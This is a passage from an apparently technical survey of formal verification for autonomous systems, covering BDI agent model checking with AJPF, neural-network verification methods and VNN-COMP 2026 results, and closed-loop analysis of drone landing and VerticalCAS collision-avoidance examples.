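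The synthesised controller is better than the rule written by hand. At distance 1 it can keep searching until the battery falls to 2, whereas "return at 4" sends the drone home two units earlier. Synthesis also shows when no controller could work. If the wind can waste any number of steps, no controller can guarantee that the drone will return once it leaves the pad, so the drone is safe only if it never takes off.

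If engineers specify only the safety property, synthesis may return a controller that never lets the drone leave the pad, so they must also specify the search. For unrestricted linear temporal logic, the worst-case synthesis time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. Synthesis is most attractive for small controllers that have not been written yet, while model checking is more direct for existing programs.

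### Agents with beliefs, goals and plans

The ground robot's program is more elaborate than a table of modes. It follows the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which programmers have used for autonomous software since the 1990s. The robot's beliefs are stored statements about itself and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or false. Its desires are its long-term goals. Its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing and the steps it has chosen to reach them. These terms refer to data structures and don't imply that the robot has a mind.

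The program runs in a cycle. It collects messages and sensor reports, updates its beliefs, and picks an intention to work on. It then selects one of the plans in its library that fit the current goal and beliefs, and carries out the plan's next step, which may be a physical action, a message, a change of belief or a new goal. The details of the cycle differ between programming languages.

A plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. In a simplified version of Gwendolen, a BDI language that Louise Dennis developed, the ground robot might have this plan:

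```
+!searched(4) : B photographed(4), ~B blocked(4)
              <- leave_pad, drive_to(4)
```

When the robot acquires the goal of having searched sector 4, it leaves the pad and drives there if it believes that the sector has been photographed and doesn't believe that the road is blocked. `~B` means that the robot has no belief that the road is blocked, which is also true if it has never looked. If the engineers want evidence that the road is open, the condition should be a belief that the road is clear. Gwendolen has separate symbols for not believing something and for believing that it is false.

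Since beliefs and goals are explicit, a verifier can check why the robot acted as well as what it did. In the deadlock over the pad described at the beginning, for example, the robot stays where it is because it has no goal of searching a new sector, so nothing triggers the plan that contains `leave_pad`.

### Separating decisions from continuous control

An autonomous vehicle also has to steer, brake and hold its course, which engineers describe with differential equations. The traditional way to model both this continuous control and the vehicle's decisions is a hybrid automaton, which has a finite number of modes, each with equations for how quantities such as speed and position change. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) gives several reasons for keeping decisions out of the hybrid automaton.

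The values a vehicle can reach in one mode depend on its values when it entered that mode, which depend in turn on the earlier modes. A verifier therefore often has to analyse the whole automaton at once and repeat the analysis after any change. Automatic methods that always give an answer exist only for limited classes of hybrid automata, and the tools for those classes scale poorly with the number of discrete states. Analysts often respond by leaving the program's reasoning out of the model and allowing every possible decision, which causes false alarms about decisions the real program would never make.

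The alternative is to build the system in layers. Dennis and Fisher's group did this for satellites that fly in formation. A conventional control system handles the continuous motion, while a BDI agent makes the decisions. A translation layer between them turns measurements into statements, so that a fuel pressure of 65.3 might become "the thruster is working" and a sudden drop might become "the thruster is broken". The agent receives only these statements, so a verifier can analyse it without differential equations.

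However, somebody has to verify the translation separately, because a badly chosen pressure threshold would give the agent false beliefs, and analyzing the agent alone could not reveal the mistake.

### Checking the program itself

Ordinary model checking examines a model of a program, and the model may be wrong. Program model checking runs the program's actual code instead. Java PathFinder does this for Java programs by executing them on a modified virtual machine (the software layer that runs Java programs). Wherever more than one thing could happen next, it saves the state, follows one possibility to its end, then returns and follows the others.

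Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) extends it to BDI programs. Bordini, Dennis and colleagues (2008) describe the algorithm in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*. The tool negates the property and translates it into an automaton, as in the five steps above. The automaton runs alongside the agent program, and together they form the product. The tool updates the automaton after each complete pass through an agent's reasoning cycle. It abandons a branch if the automaton can no longer reach acceptance on the current run, and reports a violation if the run closes a loop of accepting states.

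Checking only after complete passes saves a lot of work. On a small program in which one agent picks up an object, plain Java PathFinder visited 11,080 states in 7 minutes and 3 seconds, while AJPF visited 11 states in 4 seconds. Other optimisations also contributed to the difference. However, these checks miss any belief that appears and disappears within one pass, so users have to make sure that their properties don't depend on such short-lived beliefs.

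An agent's behaviour also depends on the information it receives from its sensors and other agents. For the satellites, Dennis and colleagues read the code of the translation layer to list every belief it could supply. They replaced the rest of the system with a stub that supplied a random selection of those beliefs each time the agent acted. AJPF treats every random choice as a branching point, so it explores all the selections. If the ground robot may or may not receive each of six beliefs of the form "sector $n$ has been photographed", there are $2^6 = 64$ combinations after every action.

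This over-approximates the world by including combinations that make no physical sense, such as a driver braking and accelerating at once, although a faulty sensor could well report that. A property that holds under all combinations holds whatever the sensors report, as long as the list of beliefs is complete. The method simplifies timing by adding new beliefs only when the agent takes an action, as if its reasoning took no time.

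### A satellite that loses a thruster

The group's largest published satellite check concerns a single satellite that must take up a position in the middle of a line. It has thrusters along three axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines, so the agent can switch to the other if one bursts. The programmers wrote the agent without verification in mind. They tested it in simulation, with a program called a "gremlin" that deliberately caused faults, and on physical test satellites in a laboratory.

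Dennis and colleagues then checked the agent's code with AJPF, allowing more faults each time.

| Thrusters that may break | Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | If planning and carrying out the plan succeed, the agent eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| x | The same, provided also that switching fuel lines works and no break is beyond repair | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
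| x, y and z | If planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes that it is holding its position or that it has a broken thruster | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

The last check covers the most faults but verifies the weakest property. A satellite that drifts away satisfies it as long as the agent believes a thruster is broken. The researchers wanted to check the stronger property for all three thrusters, but the automaton became too large to build in a reasonable time.

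Model checking did improve the program. It showed that the agent couldn't cope with information that changed very quickly, so the researchers added several plans. In one case, a thruster broke after the agent had already abandoned its manoeuvre. In another, a thruster that the agent had repaired was reported broken again. AJPF tries the second fault at every moment, so it found gaps that simulation and the laboratory tests had missed. A tester would have to cause the fault at exactly the wrong moment to find them.

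The method was slow, and its largest check covered about 3.5 states per second on a laptop of the time. An earlier comparison shows how much running real code slows the check. In 2011, Dennis and colleagues reported on a program for two rubbish-collecting robots. Spin, a widely used model checker, had verified one property of the program in 65 seconds, covering 333,413 states, using a version translated into Spin's own input language. AJPF needed nine hours to verify the same property, although it visited only 23,655 states, because the virtual machine had to execute many Java instructions at every step. A modern computer would cut these times, but faster hardware alone won't solve the problem, because the number of states grows exponentially as designers add agents.

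For a critical agent with a modest number of inputs, it is worth waiting an hour or even a night to check the code that will actually run. For a larger program, the only practical option may be to translate it into the language of a faster tool, and then someone has to show that the translation is faithful.

### Correct choices and true beliefs

Dennis and Fisher's group deliberately states all three satellite properties in terms of what the agent believes. For an ordinary safety property, a verifier proves $\Box\neg\mathit{bad}$, that nothing bad ever happens. The group instead proves $\Box\mathbf{B}\neg\mathit{bad}$, that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. They argue that nobody can model the real world completely, and that the most important question about an autonomous system is whether it ever deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. They are comparing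 the agent with the human pilot or operator it often replaces.

The comparison is partly justified, because a regulator investigating an accident will want to know whether the decision was unreasonable or the information was wrong, but that distinction doesn't help the person under the rubble. A property about beliefs is also easiest to satisfy for an agent that knows very little. For example, a ground robot that can't detect holes never drives into a hole that it believes is there.

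To prove anything about the world, the verifier has to add assumptions. In one of the group's examples, which resembles the rescue team, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person. The researchers used AJPF to prove that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. This holds even if the robot's camera is broken. They then assumed that the robot believes it sees a person exactly when it is in the same square as one, that it is always in the square where it believes it is, and that the person stays in one place. From these assumptions, they proved that the robot eventually finds the person.

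The proof needs every assumption. It fails if the person can move, for example, because the robot and the person might keep missing each other. The assumption about sight is the most doubtful for a real robot, because no detector is always right. The researchers suggested replacing it with a probability, such as sensor data being correct 98 percent of the time, but left this for future work.

The same approach can connect an agent to a proof about physical motion. Other researchers had used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix decisions with continuous motion, to show that any number of cars on a motorway with any number of lanes don't collide if each car accelerates only when the gap ahead is safe according to a certain formula. Dennis and colleagues wrote a cruise-control agent with further goals, such as driving at the speed limit, and verified with AJPF that it accelerates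 only when it believes the gap is safe, so the extra goals never override the safety rule. Both proofs would still be valid if a programmer made a mistake in calculating the formula, but the agent would then have a false belief about the gap and could cause a crash.

The rescue team's specification should therefore list the ground robot's beliefs as assumptions and name the component responsible for each. For example, the belief that sector 4 has been photographed depends on the drone and the radio, and the belief that sector 4 is empty depends on the neural detector.

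### Agents written in different languages

BDI agents on the same team may be written in different languages, perhaps because they come from different suppliers. Dennis and Fisher (2008) addressed this problem in *Programming Verifiable Heterogeneous Agent Systems*. They built a team of three agents, one each in Gwendolen, SAAPL and GOAL, that shared out work using a simple version of the contract net, a standard procedure for allocating tasks. The Gwendolen agent, acting as manager, asked the other two in turn whether they could do a task and accepted the first offer.

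The three programs can run together because the interpreters that execute them use a common set of Java classes, the Agent Infrastructure Layer. This layer provides standard structures for beliefs, goals, plans and intentions, and each interpreter defines its own reasoning cycle on top of them. AJPF reads beliefs and goals from these common structures, so it can check a property of the team without being adapted to each language. The SAAPL interpreter took about a week to write and the GOAL interpreter about two.

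Some differences remained. The agents had to agree on what a message meant, and they used one type of message to tell the receiver to perform a task. Goals in GOAL can only describe a state to be reached, not an action to perform, so the researchers had to define a special way for the GOAL agent to handle such a message.

The 2008 paper reports model-checking only "simple programs" in the three languages. In 2011 Dennis and colleagues wrote that they had also verified the mixed team, but they did not give the property checked, the number of states or the time taken. Their detailed results, like those of Bordini and colleagues, come from teams written in a single language. The work shows that one tool can handle a mixed team of this kind, but it provides little evidence about how large or complicated the team could be.

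The interpreters also differ from the languages they implement. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that their version of SAAPL doesn't exactly match the published definition. For example, they added a rule for physical actions and let Java decide the order in which agents take their turns. They deferred proving how closely the two versions correspond. A result from AJPF therefore applies to a program as this interpreter runs it. If the robot in the field uses the supplier's own interpreter, somebody has to show that the two interpreters behave alike in every respect that matters to the property.

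The team was also mixed only in a narrow sense. All three languages store beliefs and goals as separate items that a tool can look up, but a neural network does not. A check of the ground robot can still include the drone's detector, because the detector's output reaches the robot as a belief that a person is or isn't there, and AJPF can explore both cases. But that check doesn't account for how often the detector is right.

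## Verifying a neural network on its own

The drone's detector came out of training, so it has no rules or plans for a verifier to read. It is still a fixed mathematical function, though, and a verifier can prove statements about it. The usual problem consists of a network $f$, a set $D$ of inputs and a set $P$ of acceptable outputs. The verifier must either prove that

$$f(x) \in P \quad\text{for every } x \in D$$

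or find an input in $D$ that breaks the condition.

In the most common case, local robustness, $D$ is the set of pictures within $\varepsilon$ of a chosen picture. Suppose the detector computes one score for "person" and another for "no person", and finds a person in the chosen picture. The verifier must then show that the "person" score is higher than the "no person" score for every picture in $D$.

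### Why the problem is hard

Most of the networks studied in verification use rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU takes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and returns $\max(0, z)$, so it is "on" when $z$ is positive and "off" otherwise. If we fix which units are on, the network reduces to a linear function, and linear programming, a fast, standard optimisation method, can check whether the required property holds for the inputs that produce this pattern. But $k$ units have up to $2^k$ patterns, or about $10^{90}$ for 300 units.

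There is good reason to doubt that any method is fast in every case, even one that avoids going through the patterns, because a ReLU network can encode the logic puzzle 3-SAT. Each clause in the puzzle joins three yes-or-no statements with "or", and the question is whether some choice of answers makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "A or not B or C" can be encoded as the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(B - A - C)$, which returns 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. If the output $y_1$ is 1 minus the sum of all such units, it reaches 1 only if every clause holds.

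Inputs such as 0.5 would break the encoding, so a second output $y_2$ sums $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ over all the variables. For $x$ between 0 and 1, this expression is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The property "no input gives $y_1 \geq 1$ and $y_2 \leq 0$" therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. An algorithm that quickly settled every property of ReLU networks would also quickly solve 3-SAT, which no known algorithm does. Deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, a result that Kouvaros credits to a 2017 paper by Guy Katz and colleagues.

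This result concerns the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test problems made from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. Four of the competing tools solved all of them.

### A network with two neurons

A tiny network shows how the main algorithms work. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, which could be readings from two height sensors on the drone, and its output measures how far they disagree:

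$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The property to prove is $y \leq 1.5$.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, passes ranges through the network. Since $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at most 2. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove the property. $y$ could reach 2 only if $x_1 - x_2$ were 1 and −1 at the same time, and the method can't rule this out because it bounds $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately.

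Now we split the problem according to the sign of $x_1 - x_2$. If the difference is positive or zero, $h_2$ is 0 and $h_1$ is at most 1, so $y \leq 1$. If it is negative, $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is at most 1, so again $y \leq 1$. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds. The bound of 1 can't be improved, because $y = 1$ when the inputs are 1 and 0.

Interval propagation is therefore incomplete, whereas a method that keeps splitting until the network is linear in every case is complete. Branch and bound combines the two. The tool first uses a fast method to compute bounds for the whole input set, and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample. If the property were $y \leq 0.9$, for example, trying the corners of the input range would immediately reveal a violation. If the tool finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, it picks a unit that could be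 on or off, splits the problem into those two cases, and repeats the procedure on each. Some tools split the input ranges instead.

The number of cases can double with every split, so a complete method may still run out of time and return "unknown".

### Exact constraints and relaxed ones

Another complete method is to write the whole network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take a single unit $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and suppose that $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$. The encoding adds a variable $a$, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off:

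$$h \geq 0, \qquad h \geq z, \qquad h \leq u\,a, \qquad h \leq z - l(1 - a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If $a = 1$, the second and fourth constraints force $h = z$, and the first then requires $z \geq 0$. If $a = 0$, the first and third force $h = 0$, and the second requires $z \leq 0$. A solver maximises $y$ under these constraints, and the property holds if the maximum is at most 1.5.

A unit whose bounds show that it is always on or always off needs no variable $a$, so tight bounds that are quick to compute make the exact problem smaller. Kouvaros's research group also searches for dependencies between units. In the example, $h_1$ and $h_2$ can't both be positive, so the solver can add the constraint $a_1 + a_2 \leq 1$, which removes one of the four combinations.

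If we let $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, the program becomes linear and much easier to solve. The two upper limits on $h$ then merge into one straight line:

$$h \leq \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

With $z = x_1 - x_2$, this gives $h_1 \leq (z + 1)/2$ and $h_2 \leq (1 - z)/2$. Adding these bounds cancels $z$ and gives $y \leq 1$. The relaxation proves the property without splitting because it keeps the dependence of both units on $z$, which the intervals discarded.

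The relaxation can still be too loose to prove other properties. In the same network, $h_1 - h_2$ always equals $x_1 - x_2$, but at $x_1 = x_2$ the relaxed constraints allow $h_1 = 1/2$ and $h_2 = 0$. A tool that relied on these constraints alone couldn't prove that $h_1 - h_2$ stays within 0.25 of $x_1 - x_2$, and would have to split the problem into cases.

The leading tools pass linear bounds of this kind through the network layer by layer. Any line $h \geq \alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on a ReLU, so a tool can adjust $\alpha$ for each unit to tighten the final bound. It can also build the result of each split into the bounds, without calling a separate solver. Most of this work is matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle many branches at once.

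Progress since the early work is easiest to see on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 cases within a limit of 116 seconds per case, and the winning tool took about two seconds on many of them. Faster hardware accounts for part of the difference.

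### What current tools can verify

The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 24 sets of problems in its main track, up from eight teams and 16 sets in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases, or 94 percent, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Almost a third of the cases came from one set of very small sentence classifiers, and it settled all of those cases. Excluding them, it settled 91 percent.

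Results varied widely between problem sets. Each average time limit in the table is the set's total time budget divided by its number of cases.

| Problem set | Network | Property | Time limit per case | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | Correct turn advice across a range of flight situations | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| YOLO | Simplified object detector, 52 × 52 pixel colour pictures | The detector still finds the object after small pixel changes | 5 min on average | 66 of 72 |
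| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | Local robustness | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | Local robustness | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Certified training | Six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify | Local robustness | 6 min on average | 38 of 60 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million parameters | Local robustness, from one changed pixel to all of them | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

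In other sets, the property to verify was that an output rises or falls as it should when an input increases, that a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable, or that a power-grid model stays within voltage limits.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner settled every case for the largest network but failed to settle 77 for vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Transformers multiply computed quantities by one another, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. The certified-training set is hard because its proposer deliberately included many cases that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

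That set also shows how much accuracy can fall when a network is trained for a wider guarantee. One network classified 83.5 percent of its test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0 percent of the pictures that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 of the full brightness range would not alter the correct answer. The same type of network, trained for changes of up to 8/255, classified 57.2 percent correctly and was provably robust on 35.5 percent. A rescue service would have to weigh the wider guarantee against the survivors that a less accurate detector would miss in ordinary pictures.

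### Wrong verdicts

The organisers don't generally know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply an input, and the organisers run the network on it. A false proof is therefore usually discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. One entrant, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200 vision-transformer cases. The set's proposers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof there could easily have gone unnoticed, and the winner's 123 is the safer figure.

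Ladner and colleagues count wrong results and missing counterexamples together, so their totals don't give the number of false proofs. Agate's total was 955, which its developer attributes largely to a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and the winner had one. The winner's error came in SoundnessBench, a set whose designers hid counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples there, while PyRAT, third overall, found seven.

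The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 cases with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. A clean record is encouraging, but any verifier may contain bugs that these problems don't expose. The organisers eventually want each tool to output its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. Until then, a team that relies on an important proof should repeat it with an independently written tool.

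It should also check what a tool means by "verified". SobolBox, another entrant, returns that verdict when an optimised search over sampled inputs finds no violation, and its developer acknowledges that this is unsound. (Sampling can support statistical claims, which belong with testing.)

### What a proof leaves out

The most obvious limit of a robustness proof is its input set. If each pixel of a 64 by 64 greyscale picture may move up or down by one shade, the set $D$ around a typical picture contains $3^{4096}$, or roughly $10^{1954}$, pictures. That is far too many to test individually, but it is only about one in $10^{7910}$ of all possible pictures of that size. If the drone moves slightly to the left, the pixels at the edge of every object change by far more than one shade, so the new picture lies outside $D$. Even thousands of robustness proofs around stored pictures may not cover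 any of the pictures the drone takes on later flights.

Proofs can cover more when a network has few inputs. The five inputs of ACAS Xu describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, so one proof can cover a region of flight situations. Another set in the competition requires properties to hold over the entire range of states of control systems with two to six variables. Several tools settled all 12 of its cases.

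Engineers can cover larger changes, such as smoke or rain, by placing a second network $g$ in front of the detector. This generator produces an image from a few settings $s$, such as the density of the smoke, and the verifier checks $f(g(s))$ for every setting in a range. Several competition benchmarks use this method. In one, the generator produces an image of a vehicle at a given distance, and another network must estimate that distance correctly. The networks have up to 68 million parameters, but the input has only five numbers, and the winning verifier settled 20 of the 21 cases. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that real smoke looks like the generated smoke.

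The ranges can also be tiny. The MetaRoom set covers indoor robots with moving cameras. The winner settled 99 of the set's 100 cases, but the camera movements in them are typically a hundredth of a millimetre or a 4,000th of a degree. A hovering drone moves much further than that between consecutive pictures.

Verifiers usually analyse a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the drone's processor rounds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a method can bound the exact network correctly and still fail to bound the deployed one. With rounding, the result can depend on the order of additions. For example, in double precision, rounding down, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, but $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next, so verifying with more precise arithmetic doesn't solve the problem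 unless the drone uses the same arithmetic.

Szász and colleagues demonstrated wrong bounds on networks they had built for the purpose. In ordinary networks, rounding differences are usually small and matter most when the two scores are nearly equal. The competition's organisers have the same difficulty, because whether a counterexample very close to the boundary is valid can depend on the software that runs the network. Engineers can reduce the risk by proving that the "person" score exceeds the other score by a clear margin, and then showing that rounding on the drone can't eliminate that margin. Fixed-point arithmetic makes this easier because its rounding error has a known limit. Engineers who compress the network to fit the drone's processor should verify the compressed version.

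The usefulness of a proof also depends on the property it proves. If the detector misses a survivor in the chosen picture, a robustness proof shows that it also misses the survivor in every nearby picture. The competition's object-detection property requires at least one box to keep identifying the object with enough confidence. A condition like that, if applied carelessly to a picture of three survivors, could hold even when the detector loses two of them.

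All these proofs concern a single run of the network. A controller that uses a network repeatedly in a closed loop needs further analysis.

### Language models

These methods can't currently prove claims about how a language model behaves, such as "it never gives dangerous medical advice". One obstacle is scale, since the largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters and many language models have hundreds of times as many. Language models are also transformers, and the competition's vision transformers were hard to verify even after their designers had cut them down to two or three layers.

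A faster verifier would still need a specification. For the claim about medical advice, $D$ would have to contain every conversation in which someone might receive such advice, and $P$ every harmless reply. Nobody can write either set as limits on numbers. The model also produces its reply piece by piece, often with some randomness, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. A proof about one run of the network would therefore cover only one piece of the reply.

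Narrower results exist for text. The competition's safeNLP set contains classifiers that recognise, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The proposers took a sentence and generated variants with the same meaning, by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. Another network, Sentence-BERT, turned each variant into a list of numbers, which the proposers reduced to 30. They then drew the smallest box that contained all the variants and asked whether the classifier, which has just 128 hidden units, gives the right answer everywhere in that box.

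The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases within the limit of 20 seconds each. They proved 418 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. Some of those counterexamples may be points in the box that no actual sentence produces. A new way of asking the question may also land outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. One suggested use for verified classifiers is to screen what users send to a larger model. The proof would then cover the filter's decision on certain inputs, but the larger model's reply would remain unverified.

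## Verifying one agent with learned parts in its environment

An agent runs its network repeatedly, and each output changes the next input, so a proof about a single run doesn't establish how the agent behaves. If the rescue drone misjudges the position of the landing pad, it flies to a slightly wrong place and takes its next picture from there.

Small error rates also add up. A detector that is right on 99 percent of frames and processes ten frames a second makes about six errors a minute. If the errors are isolated, the next frame may correct each one before the drone has moved far. At the same accuracy, all six could come in a row, which is plausible because consecutive frames look alike, and the drone would then act on false information for more than half a second. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* points to a separate group of methods for control systems that contain networks.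 These methods use specifications about the state of the controlled machine, such as its position, as well as the network's output.

### A landing loop worked by hand

Suppose the drone hovers above the pad and corrects its sideways position after every frame (all numbers are illustrative). Let $x$ be its distance in metres to the right of the pad's centre line, and let $\hat{x}$ be a network's estimate of $x$ from a picture. The controller moves the drone back by half the estimate:

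$$x' = x - 0.5\,\hat{x}.$$

The drone starts within 1 metre of the centre line, and the estimate is never wrong by more than 0.2 metres. We can write $\hat{x} = x + e$ with $|e| \leq 0.2$, so that $x' = 0.5x - 0.5e$ and

$$|x'| \leq 0.5\,|x| + 0.1.$$

The bound falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and settles at 0.2.

Reachability analysis automates this kind of calculation. It computes the set of all states the closed loop could be in after one step, uses that set to compute the next, and checks whether any set contains an unsafe state. The exact sets are usually too complicated, so tools compute over-approximations.

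The quality of the over-approximation matters a great deal in a loop. A simple tool might store separate intervals for $x$ and $\hat{x}$ without recording how they are related. At the start, it would allow the drone to be at 1 metre while the estimate is −1.2 metres, although the estimate would then be wrong by 2.2 metres. The tool would calculate that the drone could move to 1.6 metres, and it would repeat the mistake at every step.

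| Step | Bound on $\lvert x\rvert$, keeping the dependence | Bound on $\lvert x\rvert$, unrelated intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3.85 |

The results in the right-hand column are sound but too imprecise to be useful. For example, if a mast stands 2 metres from the centre line, the tool raises a false alarm at step 2.

A tool can reduce the damage by splitting the starting range. With 20 pieces, each 0.1 metres wide, even the simple method gives a bound of 0.65 after one step, close to the true 0.6. But a model with six variables would need $20^6$ pieces, or 64 million. It is often better to carry formulas from step to step instead of intervals. After two steps,

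$$x_2 = 0.25\,x_0 - 0.25\,e_0 - 0.5\,e_1,$$

which gives a bound of 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.4. This works because the estimate lies between two linear functions of the state, $x - 0.2$ and $x + 0.2$, and network verifiers can compute linear bounds of this type.

The loop also shows when occasional large errors matter. Suppose the estimate is sometimes wrong by up to 1 metre. A drone that has settled within 0.2 metres can drift to 0.6 metres after one such error, 0.8 after two in a row and 0.9 after three. If the pad extends 0.85 metres from its centre line, the drone can tolerate two errors in a row but not three. If errors occurred independently on 1 percent of frames, three in a row would occur about once in 28 hours of flight, but glare on the camera could affect consecutive frames and cause three in a row on the first landing.

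### What an algorithm can decide

The landing loop has a proof that covers all time, because a drone within 1 metre of the centre line is still within 1 metre after the next step. No general method settles such questions for every neural agent. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a simple type of agent. A ReLU network, or a combination of several, reads the environment's state as a list of real numbers and chooses an action. The environment then moves to one of a limited number of possible next states. Even if there is always only one possible next state, no algorithm can always decide whether the agent will eventually reach a given kind of state.

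The proof makes the loop imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A real number can store part of the tape, so that 0.121 holds the symbols 1, 2 and 1. Multiplying by ten and removing the whole-number part reads the first symbol, while adding a new symbol in front and dividing by ten writes one. Simple networks can perform these operations. The loop reaches its target state exactly when the imitated program halts, which no algorithm can decide for every program. The researchers show that either the environment or the agent's network can do all the computing while the other does almost nothing.

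The construction needs numbers with unlimited digits, which no drone's computer can store. A state made of three 32-bit numbers has at most $2^{96}$ values (about $8 \times 10^{28}$), so an algorithm could examine them all in principle, but not in practice. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs for particular agents, as the landing loop shows.

Akintunde and colleagues make the problem decidable by limiting the number of steps. They use a bounded form of computation tree logic, which can express that something holds after $k$ steps in every possible run, or in at least one. Their tool, VenMAS, chains $k$ copies of the network and the environment, feeding each copy's resulting state into the next. It writes the chain as a mixed-integer program, using the ReLU encoding described for single networks, and adds the negation of the property. Any solution is a run that violates the property. If there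 is no solution, the property holds up to step $k$, subject to the solver's numerical tolerance of $10^{-6}$.

Finding a safety violation within $k$ steps is NP-complete, just as it is for a single run of a network. But the programs are larger, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. With three possible next states at each step, ten steps have $3^{10}$ = 59,049 possible paths. VenMAS can put all of them into one program or write a separate program for each path and solve these in parallel.

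The researchers first tried the tool on a game in which an agent crosses a frozen lake, a three-by-three grid of tiles with two holes. The ice is slippery, so the agent may move in the direction it chose or to either side. The network has two hidden layers of 32 units. VenMAS proved that the agent avoids the holes for ten steps. This took 111 seconds with separate programs, whereas the single program needed almost an hour for eight steps and ran out of time at nine. When the next tile is uncertain, the single program must use loose bounds that cover all three possibilities.

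The tool also found that the agent can't guarantee that it will be at the goal after any given number of steps up to ten. This isn't necessarily a fault in the training. If an agent that slides into the edge of the grid stays where it is, any agent could slide into the edge at every step and never leave its starting corner, whichever directions it chooses.

### Correct advice and an unsafe flight

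The proofs about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks cover one advisory at a time. Akintunde and colleagues examined a related system, VerticalCAS, in a closed loop. Every second, VerticalCAS advises a pilot whether to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 20 units. The inputs are the other aircraft's relative altitude, the pilot's own climb rate, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

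In the scenario, the other aircraft is flying level, 129 to 133 feet below, and the two will lose horizontal separation in 25 seconds. The pilot is descending towards it and may respond to advice with any of three accelerations. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically. For an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, VenMAS found the following run. The speeds and separations for the first two seconds follow from the model's equations.

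| Time | Climb rate (feet per second) | Vertical separation (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −22.5 | 129.0 |
| 1 s | −14.45 | 110.5 |
| 2 s | −6.4 | 100.1 |
| 3 s | +1.65 | 97.7 |

The system advised a climb at every step, so the run satisfies the sensible single-step property "advise a climb when descending towards an aircraft just below". The pilot obeyed, accelerating upwards at a quarter of gravity, or 8.05 feet per second squared. An aircraft descending at speed $v$ with upward acceleration $a$ loses another $v^2/2a$ in height before it levels off. Here that is about 31 feet, and only 29 feet were available, so no advice could have kept the aircraft more than 100 feet apart at that acceleration. At a third of gravity, the descending aircraft would have lost 24 feet and met the requirement.

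Engineers could therefore require earlier advice or a stronger response from the pilot, but retraining the networks to give different advice in this position wouldn't help. The violation is also less serious than it sounds, because the aircraft still had 22 seconds of horizontal separation, and in the faster descents that broke the requirement, they later moved apart again. Akintunde and colleagues checked only the loop, not the separate networks, so the run shows how one kind of property can hold while the other fails, but not how often this happens.

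The experiments covered the first ten of the 25 seconds. For initial descents of up to 37.5 feet per second, the single program produced a result for the tenth second in less than three seconds of computing. Between 39 and 40.5 feet per second, where the starting positions are probably close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, it took between one and 30 minutes. At 43.5 feet per second, every version of the method reached the one-hour time limit without finishing.

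### The reach of current tools

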